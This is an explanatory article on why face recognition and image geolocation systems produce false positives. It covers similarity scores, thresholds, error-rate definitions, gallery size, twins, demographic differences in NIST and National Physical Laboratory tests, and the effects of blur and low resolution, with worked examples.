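# False Positives and Failure Modes of AI Facial Recognition and Image Geolocation on Poor or Unusual Inputs

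## What do face recognition and geolocation systems compute, and what counts as a false positive?

Face recognition systems automatically compare face images to find out or check who a person is. Visual geolocation systems estimate where a photograph was taken from what it shows, such as buildings, plants, road markings or the writing on shop signs. Police forces, journalists and private researchers use these tools when a picture comes without a name or coordinates, and sometimes they need both for the same picture.

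Work on automatic face recognition began in the mid-1960s. Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had people mark landmarks on a photograph by hand, and a computer then compared 20 distances between those landmarks, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Since about 2014 developers have replaced such hand-picked measurements with neural networks, which are programs trained on large numbers of examples. Geolocation systems now use neural networks too.

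Loosely, a false positive is an output that links a picture to the wrong person or place. Measuring false positives requires a more precise definition, because they include different kinds of error. For example, published error rates count a phone unlocking for a stranger differently from a police search that lists fifty people, none of them the suspect.

### From a photograph to a score

A face recognition algorithm has a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, usually straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 × 112 pixels. A phone photo may be 3,000 × 4,000 pixels, so most of the detail is lost before recognition starts. The National Academies point out that pores and single hairs are no longer visible at the smaller size.

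The feature extractor is a neural network that passes the square through many layers of weighted sums and outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. During training, developers feed in photographs labelled by identity and adjust the weights so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. No single number has to represent a feature a human would recognise, such as the width of a nose. Templates also have no agreed format. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, which covers software that developers sent to the US standards institute NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

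The comparator takes two embeddings and produces one number, the similarity score. Vendors generally keep their method secret, but a common choice is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

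Real embeddings are long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probe (the image an investigator searches with) has the embedding (1, 2, 2), and the gallery (the database of known faces) holds Anna at (2, 1, 2), Ben at (2, −1, 2) and Carla at (2, 1, −2). All four arrows have length 3, so each score is the sum of the products divided by 3 × 3 = 9. Anna scores (2 + 2 + 4)/9 ≈ 0.89, Ben scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9 ≈ 0.44, and Carla scores (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0.

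A threshold is a cut-off on this score. With a threshold of 0.8, the system reports only Anna. At 0.4 it reports Anna and Ben, and at 0.95 it reports nobody, even if the probe shows Anna.

If we remove Anna from the gallery and run the same probe again, Ben comes first with 0.44. His score hasn't changed, but it is now the highest in the gallery, which makes him the rank-one candidate. A system with a threshold of 0.4 would report him as a match. The National Academies describe searches for people who are not in the database as the primary source of false matches.

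The 0.89 in the example is a cosine, not an 89% chance that the probe shows Anna. Vendors also use different scales. Some report scores from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* mentions a threshold of 0.8 for one supplier to the British police and thresholds between 3052 and 3981 for another. Low scores are ambiguous too, because two pictures of the same person will score low if one is badly out of focus.

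### Three ways of using the score

One-to-one verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person. When a traveller at a passport gate claims to be the passport's holder, the system compares the live face with the one stored picture and rejects the traveller if the score is below the threshold. Rejection is often the correct result.

An investigative search starts from a face with no claimed identity, typically a still from a surveillance camera. The system ranks the gallery by score and returns the top candidates for a human to review. Policy sets the number of candidates, and there is usually no score threshold. Without a threshold, the search always returns someone unless the software cannot extract a face from the image or a quality check rejects the image before the search.

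Investigators have a reason to want weak matches, since a weak lead may be the only one they have. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that British forces complained when a more accurate version of their national face search produced fewer potential suspects.

In a live watchlist search, cameras film passers-by, software compares each face with a list of wanted people, and an officer gets an alert only if the best score clears the threshold. For nearly everyone, the correct result is no alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street on 6 January 2026, with 16,843 images on the watchlist and an estimated 18,285 faces seen. There were 12 alerts, about one for every 1,500 faces, and the force confirmed all 12 as correct. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial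 recognition alerts* reports that the force gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, or roughly ten false alerts.

### Counting the errors

Because the modes differ, so do the error rates. The false match rate (FMR) belongs to single comparisons. If T is the threshold:

FMR(T) = comparisons of two different people that score T or higher ÷ all comparisons of two different people

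Searches need two further rates, and each has its own denominator. A mated search is one in which the person in the probe is in the gallery, and in a non-mated search that person is absent. For a gallery of N people and a candidate list of length R, Grother and colleagues define the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) like this:

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return at least one candidate scoring T or higher ÷ all non-mated searches

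FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches in which the right person is outside the top R candidates or scores below T ÷ all mated searches

FMR and FPIR are easy to confuse but can differ enormously, because one search compares a face with every image in the gallery. Grother and colleagues give an example with a gallery of 26.1 million images, where false positives in 0.25% of non-mated searches (the FPIR) correspond to an FMR of about 1 in 10 billion.

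Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false positives. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures both effects for the Cognitec software used in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, searched with photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. It ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches. Here are the report's percentages as counts per thousand.

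| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 mated searches (FNIR) | False positives per 1,000 non-mated searches (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 produces eight more correct matches per thousand mated searches and about 300 more false positives per thousand non-mated searches. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on who has to deal with the false positives. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough staff to review ten cases an hour. It could aim for an FPIR of 0.024, or 240 false alarms a day, which is as many as those reviewers could check if they worked around the clock. The Cognitec figures come from photographs that are in focus and show the whole face, so they describe the easier cases in police work.

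With the threshold removed, the same software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, a hit rate of 99.91%. Its FPIR, however, is effectively 100%, because any candidate it returns in a non-mated search is a false positive. Many academic benchmarks include only mated searches and report only the hit rate, so a reader who sees "99.9% accurate" cannot tell what happens when the person in the probe is not in the database.

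For investigative searches, then, the machine's own FPIR is uninformative, and the false positive that matters is a wrong candidate that the human reviewer accepts as a match. This can happen in a non-mated search, when the reviewer picks one of the strangers on the list, or in a mated search, when the reviewer passes over the right face and chooses another.

Tests of live search count each walk by one person past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers who had made almost 4,000 such walks through crowds in London and Cardiff in 2022. With 180,000 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 63 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 83.1% of those who were on the list and raised no false alerts. At a threshold of 45 it recognised 93.8%, but with the volunteers' own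 pictures off the list it raised 48 false alerts, an FPIR of 1.20%. At 55, three people triggered all seven false alerts. The FPIR is an average, and someone who resembles a face on the list may trigger repeated false alerts while most people never trigger any. For a list of 18,000 images, which is closer to the size police use, the laboratory expects about one false alert in 5,700 walks at a threshold of 55.

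The chance that a particular match is wrong depends on the share of searches that were non-mated, as well as on FPIR and FNIR.

### Places instead of people

Geolocation systems come in three main kinds. *Recognition through Reasoning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them, classification and retrieval, as the traditional approaches. In classification, designers divide the map into cells, and a network assigns each cell a probability. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a blank wall has a top-ranked cell. The size of the cells limits how precisely the system can locate a photograph.

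Retrieval systems keep a large database of photographs with known coordinates, embed the new picture, and return the location of the photograph with the closest embedding. This works like face search, but matches places instead of people, and it depends just as heavily on what is in the database.

The newest kind of geolocation system uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It can list clues, such as the script on a sign or the style of a roof, and then name a city. Some VLMs rely only on the picture and their training, while others can also use search tools, for instance to look up a legible shop name. The written clues make an answer easier to check, but the city can be wrong even when the list of clues reads well.

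The basic measure for all three is distance error, the distance over the Earth's surface between the estimated point and the true one. Researchers usually summarise it as accuracy within a radius, the share of photographs with an error below some limit. Li and colleagues use 25, 200 and 750 km, which correspond loosely to a city, a region and a country. If five photographs have errors of 3, 18, 140, 600 and 8,000 km, accuracy is 40% within 25 km, 60% within 200 km and 80% within 750 km. The median error is 140 km, but the mean is 1,752 km because one estimate was on the wrong continent. Accuracy within a radius does not reflect the size of that error, since errors of 751 km and 8,000 km both count as outside the 750 km limit.

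Distance error is also distorted when a VLM answers with a place name, because Li and colleagues convert the name to the coordinates of the centre of that city or country. If a model answers "Brazil" for a street in Porto Alegre, in the far south, the answer is correct, but its distance error is well over 1,500 km.

One kind of false positive in geolocation is naming a wrong place. Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the radius allowed, so the answer that was 140 km off is right at 200 km and wrong at 25 km. For a system that always answers, the false positive rate at a given radius is 100% minus the accuracy. If the system may decline, the rate can be lower than that, because a refusal is neither a correct answer nor a false positive. Developers can train a system to decline. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their model partly with a reward for judging whether a picture can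 be located at all.

The other form is accepting a false claim. For example, someone posts a picture of a flooded street with the name of a city, an analyst asks a model whether the picture shows that city, and the model confirms it although the street is elsewhere. The rate here is the fraction of tested false claims that the model accepts. This error is similar to a false match in one-to-one face verification, except that a VLM has no stored picture of the city to compare against and usually no fixed threshold.

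Face search and geolocation systems both return the closest match according to similarities learned in training, however poor that match is, unless someone has built in a threshold or a way to decline. Face search chooses from a gallery, which is a closed list of people. If the person isn't on it, every name is wrong, and a close resemblance doesn't make a name partly right. Geolocation chooses from a continuous map. Any genuine photograph was taken somewhere on it, so a right answer always exists, and a wrong one can be off by a street or by an ocean. Geolocation systems that use retrieval fall in between, because their reference photographs are also a closed list, and they can only match a village missing from the database to some other village.

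## Why does a face search return a convincing stranger?

A face search with no threshold always ranks someone first, as it did with Ben once Anna was no longer in the three-person gallery. Ben's score of 0.44 was unremarkable, but a real gallery holds thousands or millions of people, and usually at least one of them looks much more like the probe than Ben did.

The highest-scoring stranger will often look right to a human as well, because that person is the best double in the entire gallery. A detective who met such a good double by chance would have good reason to find it remarkable, but should expect to find one after searching 12 million faces.

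### The best stranger improves as the gallery grows

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that scores between strangers follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08. About one stranger in 500 then scores above 0.33, so the highest-scoring stranger in a gallery of 500 will score near 0.33. In a gallery of 50,000, the highest-scoring stranger will score near 0.43, and in a gallery of 12 million, near 0.52.

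The score for two photos of the same person depends only on those photos, so it doesn't change when the police enrol more people. A sharp pair that scores 0.70 comes first in all three galleries. A pair that scores 0.45, perhaps because the probe is dark, will usually come first among 50,000 people, but among 12 million, about 70 strangers will score higher.

Several experiments reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern. Pangelinan and colleagues found that strangers' match scores rose as more people were enrolled, while the scores of true pairs hardly changed. Vareto and colleagues tested galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that rank-one accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same amount. In their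 own experiment, Argueta and colleagues put the best-scoring stranger from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots into photo lineups. Witnesses made more wrong identifications, and were more confident in them, when the stranger came from a larger gallery.

The best stranger's score rises slowly as the gallery grows, though, which is why face search works on large databases at all. In the invented example, a gallery 240 times larger raised it by only 0.09. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a similarly small effect on mated searches, in which the person is in the gallery. With 640,000 people in the gallery, the most accurate algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.27% of searches. With 12 million, it failed in 0.45%, so most true pairs still scored higher than the best look-alikes.

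Searches miss many more people when the system needs a threshold. To limit false positives to one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in a gallery of 12 million, an operator has to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all those look-alikes, which also rejects correct matches with lower scores. At that setting, three of the best algorithms of 2018 missed between 11% and 16% of the people who were in the gallery.

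Ageing is one reason, because it lowers the match score between two photographs of the same person until a look-alike can score higher. In a gallery of 3.1 million people, a Microsoft algorithm put the wrong person first in 0.32% of searches when the photographs were about two years apart and in 1.6% when they were 18 years apart. For an algorithm from the US company Rank One, the figures were 2.1% and 15.4%. Developers have since improved on these results. The National Academies report that, with good photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9% of searches for people who were in a gallery of 12 million mugshots.

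### How likely is at least one false match?

The effect of gallery size on false positives is simple to calculate if we treat each comparison as a separate draw. One comparison between strangers stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. All N comparisons in a search stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the search returns at least one false match, so:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

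Grother (2026) gives this formula in *Face Recognition*, his lecture slides on NIST's tests, and approximates FPIR as N × FMR when that product is far below 1. In his example, a casino has a list of 500 known cheats and software set to an FMR of one in a million. Each visitor who is not on the list has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so the casino should expect five false alarms if 10,000 people visit in a day.

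N × FMR is also the expected number of false matches per search, and this remains true when the number is larger than 1. Here are the results for several gallery sizes at the casino's FMR:

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

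One in a million is also the rate Apple claims for Face ID, which checks a face against the phone's owner. That rate is very good for a phone, but in a search of 12 million people it would produce about a dozen wrong names, with only about a six in a million chance of producing none. Argueta and colleagues mention police searches against databases of more than 70 billion images. At an FMR of one in a million, 70 billion comparisons would produce about 70,000 false matches.

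An operator needs a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 12 billion comparisons to get at most one false positive in 1,000 searches for people who are not in a database of 12 million people.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats the comparisons in a search as independent, but they all share one probe. If the probe shows someone with a common kind of face, many comparisons will score high together. False positives therefore concentrate on certain people, as they did in the Corsight test, where three people triggered every false alert at one threshold.

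Suppose that 1% of the population have an FMR of one in 10,000 and everyone else has an FMR of zero. The average is still one in a million. In a gallery of 50,000 people, searches for that 1% return five false matches on average, and more than 99% of them return at least one, while searches for everyone else return none. Overall, about 1% of searches return a false match, compared with the 4.9% predicted by the formula, even though the expected number of false matches per search is 0.05 in both cases.

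A single FMR for the whole gallery is also unrealistic, because algorithms rarely match strangers who differ in sex, age or ancestry. Grother shows results for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, using a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm with one threshold for everybody. Two different Polish men matched in about 1 of 24,000 comparisons, and two different Ghanaian men in about 1 of 1,550. When one man was Polish and the other Ghanaian, the rate was about one in a million or lower.

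Most of the false matches for a given probe come from the part of the gallery that shares its demographics. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but does not noticeably affect searches for women. A gallery of 12 million people may therefore behave like a much smaller one when the probe comes from a rare group. The average false match rate over random pairs will understate the risk of a false match for a probe from the largest group.

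Grother works through a case in which false matches happen only within each of two groups. The gallery holds 20,000 people from the first group, which has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from the second, which has a rate of 1 in 10 million. Multiplying each group's size by its false match rate gives a false positive rate of 0.2 for searches with faces from the first group and 0.008 for the second. If the operator searches 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the gallery, the first group gets about 200 false positives and the second about 8, so the first group gets 96% of the errors although it makes up only a fifth of the gallery.

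The third problem with the formula is that some search engines don't run N separate comparisons. The National Academies describe engines that organise the gallery in advance as a tree or graph and examine only parts of it, and others that use a prebuilt data structure to make results more stable across demographic groups. Such engines are a sizable minority, and their scores differ from those of one-to-one comparisons. Grother reports that with some algorithms FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An engine could do this by adjusting its scores for gallery size, so that a look-alike must resemble the searched face more closely to pass in a larger gallery.

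That kind of adjustment helps only when the operator uses a threshold. In an investigative search without one, the most similar stranger still ranks first and looks more like the probe in a larger gallery. For a system with a threshold, the safe course is to measure FPIR directly on a gallery of the intended size, with demographics similar to those of the people it will search for.

### Twins, sisters and unrelated look-alikes

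Identical twins are the hardest case, and NIST has a separate evaluation for them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) covers one-to-one verification, where the software decides whether two pictures show one person or a pair of twins.

In NIST's 2018 test of five algorithms, Grother and colleagues put one twin from each pair into a gallery of about 640,000 people and searched with a picture of the other. The wrong twin came first in 99% to 100% of searches for identical twins and 64% to 68% for fraternal twins. The exceptions among fraternal twins were mainly brother-and-sister pairs. The algorithms usually failed to distinguish same-sex fraternal twins, even though they are no more alike genetically than ordinary siblings.

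These searches used no threshold, so someone had to rank first, and a twin was the likely candidate. The National Academies describe a similar trial that searched for a woman in a gallery containing her adult sister and 12 million unrelated people. Every algorithm ranked the sister first. She scored higher than the unrelated people but lower than a true match would, so an operator could have set a threshold that rejected her. According to the National Academies, this would not work for identical twins, who almost always produce high-scoring false matches.

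Part of the problem is that the software shrinks the face to a small square, which removes most moles and scars. These marks can distinguish identical twins, at least adult ones, but a human reviewer needs a sharp, high-resolution picture to see them. Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases in which people may do better than algorithms, if the pictures are good enough.

By his figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins. A gallery of 12 million Americans would therefore contain about 84,000 identical twins, each of whom could be blamed for something their twin did. Apple likewise says that its one-in-a-million figure for Face ID does not hold for twins, siblings who look like the phone's owner, or children under 13.

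Newer algorithms are far better at recognising one person across very different photographs. When Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, ten algorithms ranked it first with high scores for search photographs that included a full profile view and a face in shadow. In June 2026 he said that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed 100% of the time if the person is in the database, the photographs were not taken too many years apart, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. He still lists twins as an exception. Tolerating more variation between photographs of one person does not help an algorithm separate two people whose faces are nearly the same.

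Most people have no twin, so the stranger at the top of a candidate list is usually unrelated to the person in the probe. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of demographic results, attributes false positives mainly to similar anatomy and notes that they occur even with pristine photos. Low resolution can add false matches, but a better camera will not prevent them all.

Some apparent look-alikes are the same person, recorded in a police database under two identities, for instance because of a labelling mistake. If a test counts the second record as a stranger, it reports a correct match as a very high-scoring false positive. Grother lists these duplicate identities, along with twins and siblings, as a cause of high scores for supposed strangers in NIST's mugshot tests. Published false positive rates at very strict thresholds may therefore be somewhat too high.

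### Which groups get more false positives?

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found higher false match rates for women than for men, for people of East Asian and African origin, and for the old and the very young. The size of the differences varied a great deal between algorithms. NIST said in its announcement that most algorithms showed some demographic difference.

The study also tested searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million US mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reports that African American women had higher rates of false positives. Not every algorithm showed this difference, and the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate.

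Those results describe software from 2019 and earlier. NIST now keeps a table of one-to-one results for algorithms that developers submit. In the March 2025 version, the algorithms compare high-quality frontal portraits of two people with the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, then reports the rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

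At this setting, the FMR of the 2023 Innovatrics algorithm varies widely by age, sex and country. In a chart of these differences, Grother highlights a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate is about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first, although the software, threshold and standard of photography are the same.

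False positive rates in searches also differ widely by sex and region of origin. NIST tested dozens of algorithms on men and women from East Asia, Eastern Europe, South Asia and West Africa. For each algorithm, it set one threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database would return a false positive. The results Grother highlights include rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

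These comparisons hold the threshold fixed, and the figures mean little unless it is stated. The National Physical Laboratory's figures for the Cognitec software are also averages over all the volunteers. At a threshold of 0.80, the average was 27 false positives per 1,000 non-mated searches, so a group with a higher than average rate would have had more than 27.

The make-up of the gallery can widen or narrow the difference. NIST warns that demographic effects grow in a search when both the gallery and the probes contain many people from the affected group. A police force that has photographed a large share of one community will find more look-alikes for every probe from that community, even if its software has the same FMR for everybody. If the software also has a higher FMR for that group, the two effects multiply.

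Whom a false match harms depends on the type of search. In a live watchlist search, an officer may stop the passer-by whose face set off the alert. In an investigative search, the police are more likely to go to the home of the person in the matched gallery photo, who may have been nowhere near the camera.

### What causes the differences, and are they now small?

Training data is the most common explanation. A network trained on few faces from some group doesn't learn to tell members of that group apart as well, so their embeddings lie closer together and more pairs of strangers score above the threshold. NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause. Grother notes that some algorithms from Chinese companies have low false match rates on Chinese faces, while many others do worse on East Asian faces. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, the Chinese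 algorithms should have the same trouble.

The explanation is hard to test directly because companies seldom publish their training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recommends more balanced data, but notes that training sets have become so large that even their owners can have trouble finding out who is in them. Researchers don't yet know which aspects of appearance account for the gaps. Skin tone and facial structure are both candidates, but most studies use categories too broad to separate them.

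Poor exposure can't be the main reason for the gaps between groups in NIST's table, because those differences in false positives appear with well-lit portraits. Cameras often underexpose dark skin and overexpose pale skin, which removes detail from the face. This certainly causes errors, but NIST ties it to misses. If one of two pictures of the same woman is too dark, their similarity score drops and the system may fail to connect them. Exposure could still matter on the street, where the Federation of American Scientists expects larger differences between groups than in benchmarks and where researchers find them harder to measure.

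If strangers from one group score slightly higher on average than strangers from another, a single threshold will produce more false positives for the first group. Operators can reduce false positives for everyone by raising the threshold, as Grother recommends, but the system will then miss more true matches. The difference in scores remains, however, so one group may still have many times the false positive rate of another after both rates have fallen.

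The security industry has argued that critics exaggerate the problem. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that only 4 of 116 algorithms in NIST's mugshot tests had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example with rates of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The rate for Black women is ten times the rate for white men, which works out at 0.01%, but the association stresses that none of these rates exceeds 0.1%. It adds that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, including early prototypes unlikely to reach customers.

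This is a fair point about one-to-one checks, such as those at a passport gate, where a rate of 0.1% lets through one impostor in 1,000. But the same rates produce many false matches in a search. Against 50,000 people from the same group as the probe, an FMR of 0.01% produces five false matches and an FMR of 0.1% produces fifty. The 1% limit that nearly all the algorithms met would allow 500. Operators would use a much stricter threshold for such a search, and the industry's figures don't show how large the gap would be at that threshold.

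NIST found in 2019 that some of the most accurate algorithms also had small differences between demographic groups, and Grother advises organisations to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary strongly. But high accuracy does not guarantee equal rates. To address whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, Grother shows the results of one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. At a threshold meant to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000, the worst rates on his chart are about 1 in 150. He reports that, as of June 2026, false match rates still depend on demographics for most of the algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests.

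## What do blur and low resolution do to a face match?

Most of the false matches described so far come from sharp photographs of people who look alike. A still from a surveillance camera may have too little detail to tell apart even people who hardly resemble each other.

Blur and low resolution first remove fine details, such as the exact shape of an eyelid or the edge of a lip. The outline of the head, the hairline and the dark patches around the eyes survive, but they are less useful for telling people apart because many people share them. The network still turns the picture into an embedding, but that embedding is further from the embedding of a sharp photograph of the same person, so the similarity score drops.

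### True pairs lose points, strangers mostly don't

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues measured this drop in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), using MORPH, a research collection of mugshots of about 26,400 people. They used each person's most recent photograph as the probe and put the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps, or shrank them from 224 × 224 pixels to as little as 28 × 28, and left the gallery photographs sharp. They ran the searches with three freely available networks, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace.

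As the probes got worse, each probe's best score against gallery photographs of the same person fell, while its best score against photographs of anyone else hardly changed. This happened with all three networks, even though MagFace and AdaFace are designed to take image quality into account during training.

With ArcFace and the strongest blur, a stranger outscored the right person in more than 1% of searches for women. With probe images of 28 × 28 pixels, this happened in more than 10%. The paper calls this a false positive identification rate, but it was measured only on mated searches, where the gallery contains the right person, so it is the share of those searches in which a stranger ranks first.

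Bhatta and colleagues describe a point at which matching "breaks". A hypothetical calculation shows why errors increase so suddenly. Suppose the highest-scoring stranger in a gallery scores 0.43, and the scores of true pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. If true pairs average 0.70, only 0.04% of them score below the stranger. If blur lowers the average to 0.60, that share rises to 1.7%, and at 0.50 it reaches 19%.

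The experiment could overstate or understate the risk of a false match in police use. The researchers had already located and aligned the faces, whereas in practice a detector might miss such a small face, and no search would take place unless an operator marked it by hand. The galleries were also much smaller than those police use, so the best-matching stranger was a weaker match than the best among millions would be.

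Artificial blur also only approximates real blur. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, compared ways of imitating low resolution when training a network. The method that performed best on artificially shrunken faces performed worst on TinyFace, a set of faces that were already small when captured. The general pattern in the Bhatta study probably carries over to real footage, but the exact percentages may not.

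### Which groups fail first?

In the same study, the difference under blur and low resolution was much larger between women and men than between African American and white people. The scores from the sharp probes may explain this. The researchers took the score that only one true pair in 1,000 falls below and subtracted the score that only one highest-scoring stranger in 1,000 exceeds. If the result is positive, the two sets of scores overlap only in those rare cases, if at all.

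With ArcFace, and with the same number of people and photographs from each group, this gap was 0.060 for African American men, 0.059 for white men and 0.018 for white women. For African American women it was −0.044, which means the lowest same-person scores overlapped with the highest scores between strangers even in good photographs. Blur lowers same-person scores in all four groups, so this overlap appears first in the groups with the smallest gaps.

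One-to-one tests order the groups differently. At a fixed threshold, African American men had a higher false match rate (FMR) than white men. In a ranked search they did at least as well, because their true pairs also scored higher, and the ranking depends only on whether the true pair or the false pair scores higher. An analyst therefore can't use false match rates from sharp portraits to predict which groups will do worst when the probe is a poor still.

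### Nobody, or the wrong person

Whether a poor probe image produces a miss or a false positive depends largely on the threshold. If the threshold is high and the gallery images are sharp, the probe scores below the threshold against everyone, including its true match, so the system returns nobody. A live watchlist camera will usually raise no alert for a blurred passer-by, even if he is on the list.

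An investigative search with no threshold returns a list of candidates even when the image is poor. The right person may be first, far down the list, or missing from the gallery, and the list looks the same in each case. Lowering the threshold when poor images return nothing recovers some true matches, but it also lets in false ones, because many strangers score as high as two photos of the same person do when one is blurred.

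*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) reports results for probe images of 14 × 14 pixels. A threshold chosen for sharp photographs accepted under 2% of the people who were in the gallery. Thresholds tuned to these small images accepted a false match in 28% to 38% of searches for people who were not in the gallery.

So "poor images cause false positives" and "poor images cause misses" can both be true of the same software.

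### Where unrecognisable faces end up

Blur and low resolution can make pictures of very different people look similar to a face recognition program, even when the people don't look alike. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a team from Amazon took 10,000 faces, damaged a tenth of them at random with blur, low resolution, rotation or covered areas, and had a program group the embeddings. Most groups corresponded to a person, but one held the damaged faces of many different people and was more than a hundred times larger than any other.

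The same kind of group appeared with real, undamaged photographs in which a detector had found faces too poor to recognise. It mixed blurred, dark, tiny and partly covered faces. This was surprising because networks for general images tend to group bad pictures by defect, with blurred ones in one place and dark ones in another. Two poor face images can therefore end up close together without sharing the same kind of blur or noise, as long as neither shows whose face it is. Deng and colleagues conjecture that this is related to how fine the differences between faces are, since they saw something similar in networks that match clothes or whole bodies.

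In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (2023), Chai, Ng and colleagues found the same effect in very small face images. They measured each face's distance from the unrecognisable group. The distances had two peaks, with the hard-to-recognise faces close to the group. They then trained a network to push those faces away from it.

### Why poor photographs on both sides are worse

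A simplified example shows what this group does to a search. Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first stands for what makes Dora recognisable, the second for what makes Emil recognisable, and the third for the direction in which unrecognisable faces lie. A sharp photograph of Dora is (1, 0, 0) and a badly blurred one is (0.6, 0, 0.8). For Emil, the sharp photograph is (0, 1, 0) and the badly blurred one is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All four embeddings have length 1, so the cosine between any two is found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results.

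An investigator searches with the blurred photograph of Dora. If both gallery photographs are sharp, Dora scores 0.60 and Emil scores 0. Dora would have scored 1 without the blur, but she still ranks first. If the gallery's photograph of Emil is blurred too, he scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ranks above her, although he looks nothing like her and her gallery photograph is sharp. With milder blur on both the search photograph and Emil's, say (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), Dora ranks first by 0.80 to 0.36.

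Bhatta and colleagues found that when one image is poor, the score for two images of the same person falls, while scores between different people stay roughly the same. When both images are poor, scores between different people also rise, so a threshold prevents fewer false matches. With a threshold of 0.62, the blurred image of Dora would produce a harmless miss against a sharp gallery but a false positive against the blurred image of Emil. Deng and colleagues make the same distinction, using the unrecognisable group to explain both false matches between poor images of different people and misses between a good and a poor image of the same person.

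If Dora's own gallery photograph is blurred too, her score may fall further or rise. The toy example would give her a perfect 1, because it treats the two blurred pictures as identical. Real photographs lose different details, and the network can compare only what both still show. Giving both images similar quality can still help. *Degrade or Super-Resolve to Recognize?* (Grm, Özata and colleagues) tests whether deliberately worsening good gallery images brings them closer to a low-resolution probe. That is different from having a few bad photographs in an otherwise good gallery, where the bad ones score higher than they should against every bad probe.

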